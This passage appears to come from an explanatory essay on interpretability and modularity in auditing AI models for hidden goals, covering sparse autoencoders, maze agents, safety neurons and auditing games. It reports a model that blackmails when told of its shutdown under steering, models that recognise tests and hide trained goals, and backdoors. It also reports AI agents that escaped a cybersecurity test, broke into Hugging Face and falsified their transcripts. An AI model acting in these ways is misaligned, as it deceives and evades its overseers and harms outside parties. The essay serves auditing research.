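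Gao and colleagues tried to get around this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. Unlike a compiler's translation, the bridges are approximate, so a finding about the sparse model may not hold for the dense one.

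If an ordinary model costs $100 million to train, a 6% penalty adds $6 million, while a hundredfold increase brings the total to $10 billion. A developer might pay the extra $6 million for a modest benefit, but would be unlikely to pay $10 billion for a general-purpose model. Even a cheap method is worthwhile only if it saves work later. Programmers benefit from an interface each time they change the code behind it. For model developers to benefit similarly, the boundaries between modules would have to persist through further training, and checks on one module would have to remain valid when other modules change.

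GRAM offers a more immediate benefit, because a company could use one model to serve customers with different permissions. But Roland and colleagues warn that using it in practice would take significant effort and that leading developers may prefer to avoid the added complexity.

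## What does modularity change for an audit of a model's goals?

Suppose auditors had a complete list of a network's parts, with an accurate description of each. They would still have to find out what the parts do together, and the amount of work depends on how many parts can affect one another. VPD's split of a small language model into 9,972 pieces gives a realistic number to start from. If an AI agent needs one minute to check one interaction, the work comes to this:

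| What can interact | Interactions to check | Time for one agent | Time for 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each piece with ten others | 49,860 | 35 days | 50 minutes |
| Any two pieces | 49.7 million | 95 years | 35 days |
| Any three pieces | 165 billion | 314,000 years | 314 years |
| Any combination | About 10³⁰⁰² | No feasible list | No feasible list |

The one-minute figure is a guess, but a different guess would change the times in every row by the same factor. The growth rates matter more. With 100 times as many pieces, the first row would have 100 times as many interactions, the second 10,000 times and the third a million times. The first row applies to an audit only if the network is modular.

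Auditors might not need the whole list. If the effects of a thousand parts simply add up, one rule covers every pair. There are also fewer pairs to check for a single token. The average token needed about 205 of VPD's pieces, which form 20,910 pairs, and one agent could check those in about two weeks. Nobody has measured which row best describes a large language model.

### Finding a goal and ruling one out

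An auditor can look for a harmful goal or try to show that the model has none. To find a harmful goal, the auditor needs one convincing trace from some parts of the network to the behaviour, and doesn't have to explain the rest of the network. The auditor can confirm the trace by changing the traced parts and watching what the model does.

An audit can be useful even if it covers only a small share of the pieces. Suppose a harmful behaviour uses 20 of the 9,972 pieces, and an auditor examines 500 chosen at random, or about 5%. There is a 64% chance that the sample includes at least one of the 20. The auditor still has to recognise it, but finding one can be enough to start an investigation.

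Ruling out a goal requires examining the whole model. If the behaviour depended on one piece, an auditor who had examined 95% of the pieces would still have a 5% chance of having missed it. If it depended on how two pieces work together, examining every piece separately might not reveal it at all. In program analysis, too, proving that there are no errors requires more coverage than finding one. Infer can report a real bug after following a few paths through a function, whereas Astrée had to account for every possible execution to prove that the Airbus software contained no run-time errors.

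Astrée's developers also had an exact definition of a run-time error. Such a definition lets a tool skip most of what a program does, as the null check did when it ignored the counter in `keep`. Harmful goals have no comparable definition, so an auditor can't tell in advance which parts of a network are irrelevant. This problem would remain even in a network with very few interactions.

### A maze-solving agent with two goals

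A small agent that moves through mazes gives an unusually clear view of a goal inside a trained network. During training, the mazes always had cheese somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. They correctly predicted its choice 82.4% of the time using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The agent therefore seems to have at least two goals, and the layout of the maze influences which one it pursues.

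They then searched the network, which has 3.5 million parameters, for activations that track the cheese. The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. They inspected these grids and found 11 channels that tracked the cheese's location. To test them, they replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. Setting one of the 128 channels' 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze.

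Researchers can sometimes find a goal's representation and use it to redirect an agent, but they can miss other ways the network tracks the same goal. In 13 × 13 mazes, Mini and colleagues measured the agent's typical probability per step of moving directly towards a square they had chosen. It was 0.647 when they edited one cheese-tracking channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11 they had found. Moving the real cheese to the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese.

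The 11 channels also track the cheese, which is the goal the agent was supposed to have. Mini and colleagues didn't locate the mechanism that draws the agent to the corner, which is the one an auditor would worry about. They could find the cheese channels by moving the cheese and seeing which activations moved with it. An auditor who doesn't know a model's goal has no equally simple experiment to run.

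### Safety behaviour and signs of being tested

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. Refusal is a broad tendency rather than a goal in itself, but it is a useful test of whether such tendencies are located in one part of a network. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that replacing the activations of about 5% of neurons restored over 90% of models' safety performance without affecting their general ability. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, 5% would be about 23,000 neurons, which form more than 260 million pairs.

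These neurons also overlap heavily with those that matter for helpfulness. Safety and helpfulness require different activation patterns in the same neurons, so an auditor couldn't tell from a list of neurons which of the two was active. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* describes a different method, which traced safety behaviour to less than 1% of parameters, mostly in attention layers. The two percentages don't contradict each other because they count different things. But the methods point to different places, so neither list is likely to be complete.

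Sometimes a single direction in a model's activations is enough to reveal a problem. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. It never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it said it suspected a test. The researchers then found directions that seemed to represent this suspicion, some of them simply by comparing "The following is a fictional scenario" with "The following is a real scenario".

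When Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often and misbehaved in up to 8–9% of cases, although the rate was 0–5% in most settings. Steering along random directions had neither effect. They think that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even the highest rate of misbehaviour was no higher than the previous model's, which was about 11%.

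The researchers didn't need to know how the rest of the network worked to do this. That also means the model might have other representations of being tested that steering left in place, so the 8–9% isn't an upper limit on how often it would misbehave outside tests.

A direction that reveals a problem today may also stop revealing it later. Henry cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which a probe's detection rate fell to zero, but only when the researchers had access to the probe or control over the model's training.

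### When each part looks harmless

Suppose one part of a model recognises tests, which helps the model understand exam questions and fiction. Another part makes it cautious, which its developers want. If the second part is active only when the first is, the model is cautious only when it seems to be taking a test. An auditor who examined either part alone would find nothing wrong, just as neither half of the system described earlier leaked its secret until someone connected the two.

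An experiment at Anthropic shows that similar features can have different effects because of their connections. In *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that were both active on the word "green" when a model had to give the colour of grass. They responded to similar text and promoted similar words, but suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature fed into features for the numerical codes that web pages use for colours. When the question was about the code for green, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

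They found the same thing with several features related to desperation. In their test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. Strengthening one of the desperation features made the model resort to blackmail, but strengthening any of the others did not. The feature that caused blackmail led to features about acting on desperation, while the others led to features about discussing it.

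Goel, Kauvar and Turner also measured how well a language model could pick out the feature that mattered from groups of three to five that looked alike. A score of 0 means always ranking the right feature first, and guessing gives 0.5. The language model scored 0.457, barely better than guessing, when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most. The score improved to 0.381 with a list of the later features that each one connected to, and to 0.355 with the list of promoted words as well.

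They had chosen only ten groups, all hard to tell apart, so descriptions probably work better for most features. But an auditor looking for a harmful goal is likely to face many hard cases, because models need to understand desperation, deception and revenge to read novels and the news. The features for these concepts are harmless in most uses, so even an accurate description of what activates a feature can't replace a description of how the rest of the network uses it.

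### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden goal, and others who don't know the goal try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. They invented a set of biases, taught a model that the systems scoring its answers during training had these biases, and trained the model to exploit them without admitting it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that teams identified the hidden goal using methods that included inspecting active sparse autoencoder features.

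*Split Personality Training* (2026) uses a version of this model based on Llama 3.3 70B. The biases are fictional, so an outside reader can't recognise an answer that exploits them. The model had also received extra training never to confess when asked. Standard methods detected the behaviour 0% of the time. In this game, splitting up activations therefore gave auditors access to something they would have had trouble finding by reading answers.

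Tools that don't split up the network can also help. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes one such tool, in which one copy of a model describes an activation in words and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from those words. Training favours descriptions that make the rebuilding accurate. In a benchmark where agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents did better with these autoencoders than with the alternatives, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

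This method translates a whole activation at once, so it doesn't require the network to have separate parts, but a reader can't check the translation part by part. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that nobody can trace a description to the part of the activation that led to it, and that the translator may describe thoughts the model never had.

Shone and Dunlap used the network's own neurons instead. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. They applied this to models with three kinds of planted behaviour:

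- a backdoor, which a particular trigger sets off
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general
- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output

The comparison pointed to neurons behind the trained behaviour, and an auditor could use it to find hidden behaviours from the weights.

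Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had. This helps an auditor, because a description of a neuron written before fine-tuning may still be right afterwards. But it also means new behaviour can arise from old parts, so an auditor who looks for a part with a harmful function may not find one.

In their study of unlearning, which is meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms that resemble backdoors. A model could therefore fail every question about a subject in ordinary tests and still have the knowledge.

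### Why planted goals may be easier to find

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself is like Infer reanalysing only the functions that an edit affects. Infer can do this because it has already analysed the rest of the program. An auditor usually hasn't analysed the earlier version of the model, and so will miss any goal that both versions share. In an auditing game, everyone knows that the goal was added in the last round of training, but nobody knows when a harmful goal would have formed in a real model.

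Szablewski and colleagues tested how much an auditor's success depends on the training method used to plant a behaviour. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines when discussing military matters. Six of their seven training methods added the quirk after the model's normal training. For the seventh, they altered some of the original data for a late stage of training and repeated that stage, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else. They could do this because the training data for OLMo, one of their two base models, is public.

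A strong quirk is easier to notice than a weak one, so they adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They point out that AuditBench, the set of 56 models with planted quirks, does not explicitly control for this.

Success still varied widely between training methods. Quirks learned during the repeated stage were usually among the two hardest kinds to identify, both by steering and with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Quirks were also harder to find when a clean model had learned them by imitating the answers of a model that had them. Activation oracles were right about these models 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for models that had learned their quirks directly. When the imitated model had learned its quirk from pairs of better and worse answers, the figure was 5.6%, lower than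 the 10.8% for quirks learned during the repeated stage.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the artificial texts used to plant a quirk leave traces of their style in the model, and that a model trained on ordinary-looking answers wouldn't pick up such traces. If so, some of the success in auditing games comes from detecting signs of unusual training data, and this would be little help in finding a goal that nobody planted.

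Mixing in unrelated training data, a common way to make such tests more realistic, didn't reliably make quirks harder to find. Across eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models, it lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two, and made little difference in the other four. The tools generally worked better when they could compare a model with an earlier version. Szablewski and colleagues consider this a problem because many leading models have no natural version to compare them with.

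These models had only about a billion parameters, and a taste for Italian food is much simpler than a goal, so we can infer little from the exact percentages about audits of leading models. The variation is more informative because it means a good result in one auditing game may not carry over to the same behaviour learned in another way.

Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours learned earlier in training to be harder to find, because they would be more entangled with everything else the model learned. This prediction is untested, as the earliest stage they altered was already late in training. However, a goal that formed over a whole training run might influence the model in many more situations than a planted quirk does, which would give auditors more chances to notice it.

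### Partial understanding at Google DeepMind

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from full reverse-engineering over the previous year. The reasons included superposition, the errors of sparse autoencoders, and self-repair, which makes the effect of removing a part hard to interpret. All three make it harder to study a network one part at a time. Another reason was that models now act over many steps and use outside tools, so much of what an auditor wants to explain doesn't happen in a single pass through the network.

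The team now prefers tasks where it can measure success, such as finding a planted goal. It counts the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as evidence that partial understanding can be enough, and notes that sparse autoencoders, which it had spent much of 2024 studying, did not beat a direction taken from a single pair of prompts. The team still considers full reverse-engineering one of several approaches worth trying.

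Neel Nanda, the team's leader, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that there was no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want. His case for continuing, which Henry quotes, is that interpretability can be one layer of defence among several, as long as it provides some signal and doesn't fail in the same cases as the others. For example, if two methods each miss 30% of harmful goals, 9% get past both when their failures are independent, but 30% do when they fail on the same goals.

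This approach depends very little on modularity. It only needs signals that carry some information, and a direction in activation space can carry information even when the network is far from modular. The approach makes an audit less likely to miss a goal, but it doesn't try to rule goals out.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. If they judge interpretability by practical tasks, it has to compete with methods that need fewer resources and never look inside a model, and work that scores well survives whether or not it led to understanding. This objection matters most when an audit tries to rule out a goal, because that requires covering the whole network. Descriptions of the network's parts might provide that coverage if they fit together, but a series of successful searches for planted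 goals does not.

### Monitoring and investigation at Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change, which Lindsey attributes partly to how newer models reason. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The other pressing need is to investigate misbehavior by finding out what the model was "thinking" at the time, or what in its situation led it to act that way.

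Of the cases compared here, investigating an incident takes the least work, because the incident shows the auditor where to look. The auditor can trace backwards from one action in one transcript without examining most of the network. The parts involved must be ones the auditor can identify and describe in that context, but the descriptions don't have to hold in every context.

Investigators haven't always been able to run the model they were studying. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. According to Henry, the investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts,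 and the investigators found successful small-scale falsifications in about 7% of those they evaluated.

### Goodfire and parallel AI researchers

Cammarata is more optimistic about understanding whole networks. If a network's neurons are readable, researchers can study the network directly instead of first training a second model to untangle it, and AI agents can run experiments on a very large scale.

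Audits have covered little so far. Henry points out that Cammarata's essay calls its audits preliminary and its one circuit graph from a trillion-parameter model hand-picked, and says that full audits at that scale haven't begun.

Goodfire's approach needs less modularity for finding hidden behaviours than for understanding a whole network. Readable neurons already help with finding hidden behaviours, even if the neurons interact a great deal. Understanding a whole network from its neurons would also require each neuron to interact with few others, or the interactions to follow simple rules.

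AI agents might make up for a lack of modular structure by doing far more work than people could. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (2026), tsogt argues that weaker models can interpret stronger ones, based on the hypothesis that different models come to represent the world in similar ways. If that is right, auditors wouldn't have to rely on an equally capable model, which might share any harmful goal the audited model has.

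Under the cost model, a thousand agents could check every pair of VPD's 9,972 pieces in 35 days. A million agents could check every group of three in about four months, but every group of four would take them nearly 800 years. Each extra piece in a combination multiplies the time by thousands, which soon outweighs the fixed speedup from adding agents. The argument for parallel work therefore depends on modularity at least as much as Goodfire's argument does, unless agents can work out which combinations are safe to skip.

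The agents would also have to combine what they found. The automated auditor in Anthropic's sabotage test lost its evidence against two saboteurs when it condensed its findings into one report. Infer avoids this problem because its summary of each function contains the information needed to analyze that function's callers. Agents that studied separate parts of a network would need summaries of how each part affects the others, and the descriptions that Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested often failed to identify even which feature caused an answer. Without better summaries, adding agents would give an auditor more leads but little more reason to conclude that a model has no harmful goal.
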